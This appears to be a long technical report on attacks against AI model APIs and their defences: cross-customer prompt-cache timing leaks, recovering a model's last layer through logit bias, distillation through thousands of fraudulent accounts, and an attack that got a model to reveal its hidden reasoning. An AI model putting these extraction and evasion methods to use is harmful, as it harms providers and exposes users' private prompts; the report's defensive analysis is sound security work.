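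In September and October 2024, researchers tested 17 providers for caching, first within one account, then between users in the same organisation, then between organisations. They detected it at eight providers. Seven of them shared a cache across all customers: Microsoft Azure, Deep Infra, Fireworks AI, Lepton AI, OpenAI, Perplexity and Replicate. At OpenAI and Azure, the shared cache belonged to an embedding model, which turns text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. OpenAI's chat model shared its cache only within an organisation, as did Anthropic's, and both companies had documented this.

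A negative result from the timing test is less informative than a positive one, because the test can miss caching. It detected none at DeepSeek, even though DeepSeek's replies included a count of how much of each prompt came from its cache. Those counts also showed that DeepSeek kept each user's cache separate.

Gu and colleagues told the providers about the leak in October 2024, and at least five made changes. OpenAI fixed the sharing in its embedding model. Other providers' changes included ending sharing between organisations and updating documentation. A provider that only documented its shared cache would not have stopped the leak, so fewer than five may have done so.

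### What a stranger can learn in practice

The leak mainly lets an attacker confirm that someone sent a text the attacker already has, but it doesn't identify the sender. Cached text expires after five minutes to 24 hours, according to provider documentation cited in *Where the Savings Go* (Sun and Xiao, 2026). The matching text also has to be long. Gu and colleagues found that their measurements became less reliable below about 1,000 tokens and were no better than chance for very short prompts.

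Reading an unknown prompt is much harder. An attacker who knows how a prompt begins could try every possible next word, keep the one that gets the fastest reply, and repeat, but Gu and colleagues could not make this work. They could not reliably detect one extra cached token. A single wrong guess also ruins every later one, and each guess enters the cache and spoils the next measurement.

In *KeyPooling*, Sun, Cai and colleagues (2026) got further by using the count of cached text tokens that some services include in each reply, which is far more precise than timing the replies. On one commercial gateway service, they recovered eight consecutive words sent from another of their own accounts. The conditions were favourable because each word was one of only four known candidates. The experiment took 258 requests, and the researchers estimate that 2,048 candidates per word would take 98,370.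 An attacker might be able to fill in a short blank in a known form, but nobody has shown that this method can read ordinary private prompts.

Coding agents make one part of the attack easier. Providers usually cache a prompt only if it reaches a minimum length, and an attacker needs matching text at least that long. Sun and colleagues examined 17 sets of public instructions from Claude Code, Cursor and OpenCode, and all of them exceeded 1,024 text tokens. An attacker can copy these instructions and then has to guess only the private text that follows them.

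### Gateways that merge their customers

Providers have become better at separating their direct customers, but a gateway can undo that separation. In late 2025, Fahey tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks and found no cache sharing between accounts that connected directly. Accounts did share caches at all three when the same requests went through OpenRouter, a gateway that sells access to many providers through one API. At Groq, every request designed to match another account's text reported a cache hit, compared with 4.8% of such requests at OpenAI.

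OpenRouter was sending its customers' requests with its own credentials, so each provider treated all the customers as one organisation. Customers who supplied their own provider keys were still kept separate. Fahey reported the problem in November 2025. OpenRouter acknowledged the report and asked to see the code, but did not respond after Fahey granted access.

The problem persisted in the summer of 2026. Sun and colleagues looked at 28 popular models on OpenRouter and detected cache sharing between accounts for 12 of them. One tested negative on the route they tried, and the other 15 were inconclusive or untested. They also ran five open-source gateways, including LiteLLM. None chose a provider credential based on which customer was calling. When customers shared a credential, all five gateways let one customer detect another's text at both OpenAI and Anthropic. LiteLLM's virtual keys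 give teams separate budgets, but those teams can still share one cache at the provider.

Gateway operators can't easily fix this with the separation that providers offer. OpenAI separates caches by organisation and doesn't let customers create extra organisations themselves. Anthropic separates them by workspace on its own API but allows only 100 workspaces per organisation. A gateway with thousands of customers therefore has to put some of them in the same organisation or workspace.

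### Why delaying fast replies does not help

A provider could keep a shared cache and delay the fast replies so they take as long as slow ones. This would still save computing time, although customers would no longer get faster replies. Sun and Xiao showed that the saved time can still be detected in the timing of other requests. A server processes requests in a queue, so when it skips work on one, every request behind it finishes earlier. In one test, a cached opening of 1,024 text tokens made all 16 requests behind it finish 68 to 69 milliseconds sooner.

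To test whether a server has cached a text, an attacker can send small requests before and after the test request and infer from their timing whether the server skipped any work. Sun and Xiao measure success as the probability that the attacker answers "cached" when the text is cached, minus the probability of the same answer when it isn't. On a vLLM server running at up to half its capacity, a single attempt scored at least 0.98 for texts of 256 tokens or more. Random delays would have to average between 0.15 and 4.9 seconds per reply to cut the score to 0.1, which would cancel much of the benefit of caching.

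Sun and Xiao ran these experiments on their own servers and did not test any commercial service. Their test had a false-positive rate below 0.61%, but its positive results could still be unreliable when matches are rare. If only one in 1,000 of the texts an attacker tries is in the cache, a positive result might be right as little as 14% of the time.

They also proved, more generally, that a provider can't let customers benefit from one another's cached text without some leakage. If customers within their rate limits can learn nothing about that text, they can't gain any speed or discount from it, and only the provider can keep the saving.

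### What isolation costs

Suppose 20 companies each have 100 employees who use the same coding agent. Each employee sends ten requests that begin with the same 8,000 text tokens of instructions, all while the cache still holds them. Input costs $5 per million text tokens, storing an opening costs 1.25 times that price, and reusing it costs 0.1 times. Sun and colleagues used the same multipliers in their cost model. With *n* separate caches and 20,000 requests, the instructions cost:

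[1.25*n* + 0.1(20,000 − *n*)] × 8,000 × $5 / 1,000,000

| Who shares a cache | Slow requests | Cost of the instructions | Who could detect a user's text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No caching | 20,000 | $800 | Nobody |
| Each user has their own | 2,000 | $172 | Nobody |
| Everyone in an organisation | 20 | $81 | Colleagues |
| Every customer of the service | 1 | $80 | Any customer |

Giving each company its own cache costs only about a dollar in this example, because each company has to store the instructions only once. Organisation-level caching is therefore a sensible default for businesses that connect directly to a provider. Giving each user a separate cache roughly doubles the cost, but that may be worthwhile if some employees handle information their colleagues must not see.

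Small customers lose more when caches are separate. A developer who sends one request pays 1.25 times the normal price to store the instructions, instead of 0.1 times to reuse another customer's copy. Gu and colleagues expected per-user caches to keep most of the benefit because different users rarely send the same long opening, but shared openings are more common now that so many people use the same few agents. Sun and colleagues replayed 5,713 requests from real chat conversations with public agent instructions added at the start, and complete separation cost 2.29 to 3.14 times as much as unrestricted sharing. *Mirage* (2026) also describes how separate caches stop timing leaks between users but give up the benefit of shared openings.

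A cheaper design shares only the public instructions and gives each customer a separate cache from the first private word onwards. In the replay, this cost 1.7% to 2.5% more than unrestricted sharing and exposed no private text. It works only if the operator knows exactly where the public part ends. If a program inserts a user's name or a list of files into the public instructions, those details go into the shared cache too.

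vLLM operators can separate any group of users by attaching a secret value to their requests, because the server reuses cached text only between requests with the same value. None of the commercial providers that Sun and colleagues measured offered customers an equivalent with a security guarantee. People who send sensitive prompts through a shared gateway can protect those prompts by supplying their own provider keys, but they must then manage an account with each provider.

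## Copying a model through its own API despite rate limits

Someone who collects enough answers from a model's API can work out part of the model or train a rival model on them, so a provider may be willing to answer one question from a caller but not ten million. Login and permission checks apply to each request separately, so all ten million can pass. Rate limits count requests, but usually per account, and a determined caller can open thousands of accounts.

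### What a rate limit allows in total

A token bucket refills an account's store of permits at a rate *r* up to a capacity *b*. Suppose each request uses one permit, and the account has *x* permits at the start of a period of length *t* and *y* at the end. The refill adds at most *rt* permits in between, so the caller can have made at most

*x* + *rt* − *y*

requests. This number is largest when the store starts full (*x* = *b*) and ends empty (*y* = 0), so the most a caller can send is *b* + *rt*. To reach that total, the caller uses the whole store at once and then uses each new permit as it arrives.

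Under a hypothetical limit with a capacity of 100 requests and a refill of 10 a minute, one account can send 100 + 10 × 60 = 700 requests in an hour. A caller with *n* accounts can send *n*(*b* + *rt*) requests, where *b* is the capacity, *r* is the refill rate and *t* is the time, so 24,000 accounts could send 16.8 million requests in that hour without any account exceeding its limit.

Tightening the limit hurts honest customers more than attackers. If the provider halves both *r* and *b*, an attacker can open twice as many accounts to compensate, while an honest customer with one account gets half the service. If each account costs *c* to open, an attacker with a budget of *M* can send (*M*/*c*)(*b* + *rt*) requests. The provider can reduce that total without reducing service to honest customers by making accounts more expensive to open, or by recognising that many accounts belong to one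 caller and making them share one store of permits.

Real rate limits are much looser than the invented one. At 4,000 requests a minute, the lowest standard limit for Claude Opus 5.5, a single account could send 16 million requests in under three days. A monthly spending cap would probably stop it first, and an account that busy would be easy to notice and ban. Spreading the requests over many accounts avoids both problems.

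### How output scores revealed a model's last layer

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues used ordinary API requests to extract exact numbers from inside commercial models. They had OpenAI's permission and worked on models available in January 2024. OpenAI and Google have since changed the API features that made the method cheap.

A language model picks its next text token by giving a score to every text token in its vocabulary. It first condenses the text so far into a list of *h* numbers, called the hidden vector, and then multiplies that vector by a fixed matrix *W*, which has one row for each text token:

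scores = *W* × hidden vector

A final step turns the scores into probabilities. GPT-4's vocabulary has about 100,000 text tokens, while hidden vectors typically have only a few thousand numbers. The model computes the scores for all the tokens from one hidden vector, so the scores are not independent of each other.

A toy model with four words and a hidden vector of two numbers shows why this matters:

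| Word | Row of *W* | Scores for prompt A, hidden vector (1, 2) | Scores for prompt B, hidden vector (3, 1) | Scores for prompt C, hidden vector (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sun | 1, 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| rain | 0, 1 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| snow | 1, 1 | 3 | 4 | 10 |
| wind | 2, −1 | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The attacker sees only the scores, but every score for prompt C is twice the corresponding score for A plus the corresponding score for B. The scores for any other prompt are also a mixture of those for A and B, because the model always starts from two numbers. The rank is the number of columns that are not mixtures of the others. Here the rank is two, so the attacker learns that the hidden vector contains two numbers.

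The attacker can also use the columns for A and B to recover *W*, up to multiplication by an unknown matrix. Side by side, the columns equal *W* times a two-by-two matrix made of the two hidden vectors, which the attacker doesn't know. In general, the attacker recovers *WG*, where *G* is an unknown *h*-by-*h* matrix. Collecting more scores won't identify *G*, because a model with the matrix *WG* and correspondingly adjusted hidden vectors would produce the same scores.

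Computers round their numbers, so with a real model no column is an exact mixture of the others. Carlini and colleagues instead measured how much each additional direction contributed to the scores and looked for a sharp drop. For five of the six openly available models they tested, the result was within one of the true size. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they got 757 instead of 768, and found that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

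No commercial API returned all the scores. OpenAI's returned probabilities for only the five most likely text tokens, but it also let callers add a bonus to the scores of tokens they chose, a feature known as logit bias. A large bonus could lift four unlikely tokens into the top five alongside the token that normally ranked first. Callers could subtract the known bonus, so each request revealed four more scores relative to that of the top-ranked token.

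For a vocabulary of 50,000, that takes 12,500 requests per prompt. Recovering the matrix of a model with a hidden size of 1,024 takes at least 1,024 prompts, or about 12.8 million requests. Carlini and colleagues report needing fewer than 20 million for ada, a small OpenAI model of that size. Finding only the hidden size took fewer requests because they could use part of the vocabulary.

| OpenAI model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the size | Cost of recovering the matrix |
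|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five sizes were correct. The researchers extracted the matrix itself only from ada and babbage, and then deleted the data. Finlayson and colleagues discovered the same weakness at about the same time, so a malicious caller could plausibly have found it too.

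The attack didn't recover any layer before the last one, and a thief can't run the model without those layers, because they compute the hidden vector. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend the method to the earlier layers, which aren't simple multiplications. They also saw no immediate practical consequence of learning the last layer, although its width is a clue to the model's total size, which OpenAI had kept secret. *Model Stealing for Any Low-Rank Language Model* (2024) studies the theft of whole models, but only much simpler ones, such as the hidden Markov models that researchers used for language decades ago.

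### What it cost to close the gap

The simplest defence is to remove the bonus feature, but developers have legitimate uses for it, such as keeping a model's output within a required format. Replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens would preserve some of those uses and still block the attack. A provider could also refuse requests that both add a bonus and ask for probabilities. Developers could still use either feature on its own, but the attack would cost about ten times as much.

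Even if the API hides all the probabilities, a caller who can still set the bonus can raise it for a token until the model picks that token, then work out the token's score from the bonus needed. The researchers' most efficient method of this kind took 3.7 requests per score, compared with a quarter of a request when they could see the top five probabilities.

Carlini and colleagues also considered limiting how many bonus requests a caller could make about any one prompt. Someone with several accounts could get around this limit unless the provider counted all its customers' requests together. Carlini and colleagues warn that such a shared record could put customers' privacy at risk.

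### Training a rival on the answers

A competitor can copy much of what a model does without access to its weights. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. According to AI researcher Nathan Lambert's Interconnects essay *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, the term originally meant training a model to match another's probabilities. People now mostly use it for training on text collected through an API, so hiding the probabilities does little to prevent it.

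AI companies routinely distill their own models into smaller, cheaper versions. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, published on 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI (which makes the Kimi models), of distilling Claude without permission. It attributed more than 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax, and reported a total of over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

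That is an average of 667 to 690 exchanges per account. An account could send that many in about an hour under the invented limit of 10 requests a minute, or in about ten seconds at 4,000 a minute. Anthropic doesn't say how long the campaigns lasted or which limits applied, but its figures don't suggest that any account had to exceed a limit.

The number of exchanges per account varied widely between companies. Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, which must have averaged at least 3,400 exchanges each, while the accounts linked to the other two companies averaged fewer than 600. Anthropic also says that these companies reached Claude through commercial proxy services whose accounts carried other customers' traffic. One service ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. These services resemble the resellers of stolen keys, but they use accounts opened under false pretences and replace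 each one that Anthropic bans.

Individual prompts could look ordinary. One example from Anthropic is an instruction to act as an expert data analyst and support conclusions with full reasoning, which any business might send. The prompt became suspicious when tens of thousands of variations arrived from hundreds of coordinated accounts. DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers, and to grade answers against a set of criteria so that the grades could guide another model's training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

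Anthropic says it traced the accounts through internet addresses, payment methods and request metadata, and that other companies had sometimes seen the same activity. Some of the metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. This is a plausible way to identify a customer, but Anthropic didn't publish the underlying records, so outsiders can't check the attribution.

### How the companies and other observers responded

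Babu reports in *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic* that Reuters received no immediate comment from the three companies. The technology site TechInformed also found no public reply from them.

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, accused Moonshot of covertly distilling American models, including Claude Fable 5. Shen (2026) reports in *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* that Randy Xian, a Moonshot employee, replied sarcastically that Moonshot must have trained its Kimi K3 model in 15 days, because Fable became public on 1 July and K3 on 15 July. However, Fortune (2026) reported on 11 June that Anthropic had released Fable 5 that Tuesday, which was about five weeks before K3's release. Developers can also add another model's answers late in training, so even a 15-day gap would not rule out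 distillation, though the short gap does make it unlikely that Moonshot built K3 mainly from Fable's answers.

China's government also rejected the American claims in September, according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

Some observers doubt that distillation helps these companies much. Lambert, in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, argues that Chinese developers aren't using the strongest American models as teachers during reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by having its attempts graded. Such grading is messy, and using the strongest models for it costs too much. Lambert accepts that Anthropic saw DeepSeek use Claude in roughly this way, but doubts that it had a substantial effect. DeepSeek accounted for less than 1% of the reported exchanges, which supports Lambert's view of DeepSeek but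 is little evidence about MiniMax, which accounted for 13 million.

The blog Interconnected argues that ending distillation would be a temporary setback for the Chinese companies that rely on it, especially the smaller independent ones. A good way to measure the benefit of distillation would be to train the same model with and without the copied answers, but an outsider can't easily do that with another company's training data.

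Others call the complaint self-serving. Anthropic used its February post to argue for restricting sales of advanced chips to China, which would also hold back its competitors. A memo from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai describes the American campaign as a way to keep the competitive order aligned with American interests. Elon Musk, who runs a rival AI business, accused Anthropic of itself stealing human programmers' work, according to Deep News' *Anthropic Accuses Three Chinese AI Firms of "Illegal Distillation"*. Several AI experts pointed out in July that a model's output isn't copyrighted.

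Fortune (2026) placed Anthropic's February accusation within a wider debate about where fraud ends and standard industry practice begins. The accusation may serve Anthropic's interests and still be true. Opening thousands of accounts under false pretences to use a service that isn't sold in one's country breaks the rules, whether or not the answers prove useful. The evidence for that part of the complaint is stronger than the evidence that distillation explains the Chinese companies' progress.

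### Later disclosures in 2026

In September the US government broadened the accusation to six companies, adding Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. NSA, CISA and FBI's *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026) claims that they extracted billions of text tokens and that distillation is the core of their development strategy. It describes proxies called "transfer stations", subscriptions bought in bulk and shared between developers, and software that switches to another route when a provider blocks one.

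Some of the advisory's details conflict. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025 and Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 that September, months after DeepSeek released R1. Either the dates are wrong or the list includes models that DeepSeek used for something later. This is a reason not to rely on the advisory for which data went into which model, though it doesn't disprove the general claim.

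At the end of September, OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* reported an attempt to collect the reasoning that the company's models write before they answer. This reasoning is valuable training material because it shows how the model solved a problem. OpenAI hides it from users, although some APIs give the caller an encrypted copy to send back with the next message so that the model can continue where it left off.

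The attackers took encrypted reasoning from one conversation and got the model to reproduce it as readable text in another, without breaking the encryption. This was partly an authorisation failure, because the server accepted the encrypted text in a conversation where it didn't belong. Johnson (2026) reports in *OpenAI reveals ‘novel’ encryption bypass used in distillation attack* that OpenAI has since fixed the fault. OpenAI attributed a "core cluster" of the activity to people working for Moonshot but gave no technical evidence.

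On 24 and 25 July, OpenAI saw 16,000 matching prompts from 4,000 users, an average of four each. A rate limit strict enough to block four prompts in two days would make the service useless.

| Campaign | Accounts | Requests | Average per account |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three companies, reported by Anthropic | About 24,000 | Over 16 million | About 670 to 690 |
| Moonshot alone, reported by Anthropic | Hundreds | Over 3.4 million | At least 3,400 |
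| Reasoning extraction over two days, reported by OpenAI | 4,000 | 16,000 | 4 |

OpenAI says it fully disrupted the operation on 28 July, almost four weeks after the first activity. By then, the number of suspicious users had reached 15,000. The rapid growth near the end suggests that the attackers first tested the method on a small scale, which would have given OpenAI a chance to catch it early.

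### Identity checks and linked accounts

An identity check makes each account more expensive to open. If fake accounts cost 10 cents each, an attacker can open 24,000 for $2,400. If a check raises the price to $20, the same number costs $480,000. A well-funded AI company could still pay that, but it would also have to replace every account the provider banned, and finding thousands of people willing to let it use their identities is slow.

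Anthropic tightened its checks on accounts for education, security research and start-ups because fraudsters used these routes most. These accounts also serve people who may struggle to prove who they are. A student without an official university address, a researcher with no employer or a founder who hasn't yet registered a company may get access late or not at all. Everyone else has to trust the provider with identity documents. The checks also don't catch subscriptions that real people buy legitimately and then share.

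Linking accounts more directly addresses the problem that each extra account raises a caller's total limit. A provider that can tell that *n* accounts belong to one caller can give them a single shared store of permits, reducing the total permits available from *n*(*b* + *rt*) to *b* + *rt*. Anthropic noticed that DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods, sent identical patterns of requests and coordinated their timing. The American agencies also suggest looking for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance.

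Honest users can produce the same signs. Students in a computing class may send similar prompts from one university network on the same afternoon, and everyone who uses a particular coding agent sends the same long instructions. When fake accounts are rare, even an accurate detector can flag mostly honest ones. Suppose a service has 10 million accounts, of which 24,000 are fake, and a detector catches 95% of the fake ones while wrongly flagging 0.5% of the others. It will flag 22,800 fake accounts and almost 50,000 honest ones, so a provider that bans every flagged account would mostly ban honest customers.

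A shared rate limit is a better first response than a ban, because a wrongly flagged customer gets slower service instead of none. Looking for patterns across accounts requires the provider to keep and compare prompts that customers may have expected it to delete.

### Giving less away in each answer

Providers can also make each answer less useful for training. In October, Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reported early evidence that new methods had cut the data distillers harvested by about 90% to 99%. Reuters' *Anthropic Says New Safeguards Sharply Reduce AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) describes these methods as restrictions on access to Claude's reasoning and puts the reduction at 10 to 100 times fewer reasoning tokens extracted. Anthropic can measure this only for distillers it has identified, and distillers who collect only final answers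 may be less affected.

OpenAI reported a similar improvement in November. According to *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), an article on the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞, attempts to extract reasoning in OpenAI's internal tests succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra but only 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra. If those rates applied to the 16,000 prompts from July, successes would fall from 8,640 to 32. However, the tests cover methods that OpenAI thought of trying, and OpenAI called the method used in July novel.

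Withholding a model's reasoning and output scores also affects honest users. Developers can use the reasoning to find out where their program went wrong, and researchers use it to study how models reach decisions. Researchers can also use output scores to see how confident a model was in each word.

The American agencies recommend going further and subtly altering the responses to suspected distillers. The attacker would then unknowingly train on poor data, but an honest customer flagged by mistake would also receive the altered responses without knowing it. With no refusal to appeal, that customer might blame the model or their own work.

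Anthropic had already tried a hidden measure of this kind for a different purpose. Fable 5, released in June, had a safeguard that weakened its answers to some requests about developing advanced AI models. Fortune reported that the safeguard was disclosed only in a 319-page safety document and caused a backlash among AI researchers. Within days, Anthropic said it would visibly pass such requests to an older model, Opus 4.8, and tell API callers why.

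Anthropic said it hid the safeguard because people can probe a visible one to find its limits, whereas it could aim a hidden one more narrowly and release the model sooner (statement reproduced in Willison, 2026). But it called the choice "the wrong tradeoff" and apologised. The same objection applies to secretly altering answers for suspected distillers. The agencies report that Chinese companies already test the quality of the answers they collect to detect such countermeasures, so altered answers are most likely to fool honest customers, who have no reason to check.

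Contract terms also burden researchers. A reader commenting on an essay by Lambert points out that the ban on using a model's output to build a competitor applies to everyone, including American academics and open-model developers. A university group training a small model on Claude's answers for a study could worry about breaking the rules, even though it uses one account in its own name and poses no threat to Anthropic's business.

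### Sharing information between providers

Attackers spread their requests across several providers, cloud platforms and gateways, so each company sees only part of a campaign. Anthropic says it shares technical signs of distillation with other AI companies, cloud providers and authorities. OpenAI shared information about the July attack with groups including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety, because it believed other companies' models had the same weakness.

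Sharing a description of a flaw doesn't harm honest users and lets every provider fix it. Sharing lists of suspicious people or payment cards is riskier. If one provider wrongly flags a customer and the others act on its warning, the customer could lose access to all the leading models at once without knowing which company made the mistake. Providers could reduce this risk by investigating shared warnings themselves before acting on them, and by giving customers a way to appeal.

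These measures all depend on the distiller sending requests. Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, reports that buying conversations from third parties is harder to stop. A proxy service could sell its customers' conversations to an AI company. The buyer would not need an account with the provider, and the conversations would come from thousands of people using the model for ordinary work.

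## What conventional API security offers, and where model services need more

Conventional API security can do little about someone who distills a model through ordinary requests spread over thousands of accounts, but it has established remedies for most of the other failures. Engineers can apply the remedies for stolen keys and missing permission checks to model services almost unchanged. Usage limits need more adaptation because they usually count requests, while account owners pay by the token.

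### Checking every request, even inside the company

In their guide, updated in March 2026, Chandramouli and Butcher advise organisations to stop treating their own network as safe and to protect internal APIs as carefully as public ones. Under this approach, a service verifies the identity of both the program that sent each request and the person or account the program is acting for. In the shop's chat assistant, the API key identifies the shop's server, and a separate login could identify the visitor. The service then checks whether the program may call the endpoint and whether the user may perform the requested action on that particular item. McHire's server skipped this last check, so any restaurant manager could have read applications to other restaurants.

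Three of the ten risks on OWASP's list concern authorisation. Chandramouli and Butcher recommend labelling every endpoint with the permission it requires and having a gateway enforce the labels. If the company refuses to put unlabelled endpoints online, a developer can't leave out the permission check by forgetting it. A developer seems to have forgotten the check on the endpoint that let any account change the LiteLLM gateway's settings. A label can still name the wrong permission, so someone has to review the labels.

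The same method can protect individual fields within an item, but a reply with five fields then needs six permission decisions instead of one, and developers have to update the labels whenever the fields change. Chandramouli and Butcher expect only sophisticated organisations to do this, and only where the risk is highest.

None of these checks protects a server that the company has forgotten. The remedy is to keep an inventory of every API, its owner and the machines it runs on, and to compare it regularly with live traffic to find undeclared servers. This would catch a forgotten model server on the company's own network, but probably not one that an employee rented with a personal card.

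Logs need to record at least when a request arrived, who sent it, which endpoint it called and whether it succeeded. A model service should also log the model, the number of text tokens and the cost, because requests made with a stolen credential may differ from the owner's only in these. Chandramouli and Butcher also recommend that companies be able to block a single credential or network address during an attack without shutting down the whole service.

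### Replacing stored keys with short-lived access tokens

A cloud platform or build system can already identify which of a company's programs it is running. Workload identity federation lets a model provider rely on that identification, so the company doesn't have to store a key.

Anthropic's *Workload Identity Federation* describes how a customer's programs get temporary access tokens. The customer first tells Anthropic which identity provider it trusts, such as AWS, Google Cloud or GitHub's build service, and writes a rule specifying which programs may act for a particular account. When a program runs, the identity provider gives it a signed statement of its identity. The program sends the statement to Anthropic, which checks the signature and the rule and returns an access token. The token lasts between 60 seconds and 24 hours, with a default of one hour, and Anthropic's software fetches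 a new one before it expires.

When short-lived access tokens replace stored API keys, developers have no key to publish by accident. If an access token ends up in a log, it stops working within a day at most, whereas most of the leaked secrets that GitGuardian confirmed in 2022 still worked in January 2026. By default, Anthropic also accepts each signed statement only once if it carries a unique identifier, so a thief who finds a used one can't exchange it for another token.

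OpenAI's *Workload identity federation* describes a similar exchange. A rule can narrow the permissions of the account it gives access to, but can't widen them. A rule can also end in a wildcard, for example to accept every branch of a code repository. Unless another part of the rule limits the branch, anyone who can run a build on any branch could get an access token, so OpenAI recommends exact matches.

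Customers can still undermine federation. Anthropic's *Authentication* warns about long-lived secrets earlier in the chain, such as a permanent cloud credential that can obtain signed statements. A thief who copies that credential can keep getting new access tokens. Customers can also easily make the mistake of leaving an old API key in place. Anthropic's software uses the key instead of federation when it finds both, so a team could set up federation correctly and still depend on a key that can leak.

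Federation is no longer a specialist feature. It covers every Claude API endpoint, according to Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation*. Customers who access the Claude Platform through AWS can use their existing AWS roles and permissions. OpenRouter, a gateway, offers federation on its Business and Enterprise plans, as described in its *Workload identity federation*.

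### Making a stolen credential less useful

Many developers will keep using API keys because they are simpler, but an expiry date limits how long a leaked key works. Anthropic offers lifetimes from three hours to 30 days, a custom period, or no expiry. OpenAI's *Best practices for API key safety* strongly recommends expiry dates. Both companies let administrators set a maximum lifetime. The key that LiteLLM's staff exposed in May and failed to revoke was for an internal system, but a 30-day limit would have disabled it long before the attacker used it in October.

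Key expiration policies may not cover old keys. Mistral AI's *API key expiration policy* is off until an administrator enables it, and then applies only to new keys. Customers must therefore find and replace their oldest keys themselves, which have had the most time to leak.

Anthropic also lets an owner disable a key and re-enable it later. An owner who is afraid that revoking a leaked key will break something can disable it instead, see which programs fail and repair them. They shouldn't re-enable a leaked key except in an emergency.

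A provider can also reject a valid key used from an unapproved IP address. OpenAI's *IP allowlist* lets a customer approve up to 50 addresses or ranges. This suits servers with fixed addresses better than staff who work from cafés. A project's list replaces the organisation's list, so a loose project list removes the organisation's stricter limits for that project. Anthropic also suggests address restrictions for API keys, although its *Restrict access to Claude with IP allowlisting* describes them as available only on Enterprise plans.

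Client certificates tie access more closely to a machine. Under OpenAI's *Mutual TLS*, the customer's server has a private key as well as its API key, and it connects by using the private key to prove that it owns a certificate the customer has approved. An API key copied from a code repository is useless without the private key, which never crosses the network. But an intruder can copy a private key stored as an ordinary file, so tying a credential firmly to one machine requires hardware that prevents the key from being copied.

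OpenAI's version also doesn't tie an access token to a particular certificate, so a thief could use a stolen token with any other certificate that the same customer accepts. Nor does OpenAI check the lists of revoked certificates that issuers publish, so a customer who loses a certificate has to change the approval settings.

| Control | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Key expiry | Optional; administrators can set a maximum lifetime | Optional; administrators can set a maximum lifetime |
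| Narrower permissions | Set for each key or workload | Follow a person or service account; can be limited to one workspace |
| Address restrictions | Up to 50 addresses or ranges | Available, possibly only on Enterprise plans |
| Workload identity | Yes | Yes |
| Spend cap | Monthly, for an organisation or project | Monthly, for an organisation or workspace |

Some customers can avoid the public internet. On request, OpenAI offers private connections for programs running in Microsoft's Azure cloud, but customers can't combine these connections with address restrictions or client certificates. For people who run their own model server, a private network is the most important control on this list, because it would have kept strangers away from the open Ollama and Ray machines even without a login.

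Apps on customers' phones can't keep a shared key secret and don't have fixed IP addresses. For iPhone and Mac apps, Anthropic accepts proof from Apple's App Attest service that a request comes from a genuine copy of the app. It then issues an access token that lasts an hour and can only be used to send messages to a model. A user could still misuse the genuine app, so the developer also needs a usage limit for each user.

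### Why a limit has to count money

An ordinary rate limit treats all requests alike. The table below shows what three calls would cost at $5 per million text tokens of input and $25 per million of output. According to Anthropic's *Claude apps gateway spend limits*, the gateway applies these prices to any model it doesn't recognise.

| Call | Input text tokens | Output text tokens | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
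| Label a short message | 60 | 8 | $0.0005 |
| Answer a customer's question | 1,000 | 400 | $0.015 |
| Review a large body of code | 200,000 | 40,000 | $2.00 |

The code review costs 4,000 times as much as the label. A limit of 1,000 calls a minute would therefore allow spending of 50 cents a minute on labels or $2,000 a minute on code reviews. If the operator lowered the limit enough to make code reviews affordable, the labelling program would stop working.

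Chandramouli and Butcher use "cost amplification" to describe an attacker spending little to make a service spend a lot. One of their remedies is to limit the values that a caller can set in a request, which on a vLLM server would include the number of answers to generate. But most of the controls they class as basic check only a request's headers, and the model's name, the prompt and the maximum reply length are all in the body. A model service therefore has to inspect request bodies from the start, which takes more resources.

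A limit on text tokens comes closer to a limit on spending. At its highest standard level, Anthropic allows 10 million input and 2 million output text tokens a minute for Claude Opus 5.5. At the prices above, using the full allowance would cost $100 a minute ($50 for input and $50 for output), or $6,000 an hour. A thief could spend more, because cached text is exempt from the limit and several classes of model can be used at once.

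### Reserving the cost before the call

A model service can reserve the maximum cost of a request before the model runs and then charge only for actual use, just as a petrol station may reserve $100 on a driver's card before the pump starts and then charge only for the fuel. The service can calculate that maximum because it can count the input in advance and limit the length of the reply.

Suppose a call has *i* input text tokens at a price of *p* each, and a maximum of *m* output text tokens at a price of *q*. Before running the model, the server reserves:

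*R* = *ip* + *mq*

Let *B* be the cap, *S* the amount already spent and *H* the total reserved for calls in progress. The server accepts the new call only if *S* + *H* + *R* ≤ *B*. When the model finishes, having generated *o* text tokens, the server removes *R* from the reserved total and adds the actual cost, *ip* + *oq*, to the amount spent. Since *o* can't exceed *m*, the actual cost can't exceed *R*, so total spending never passes the cap.

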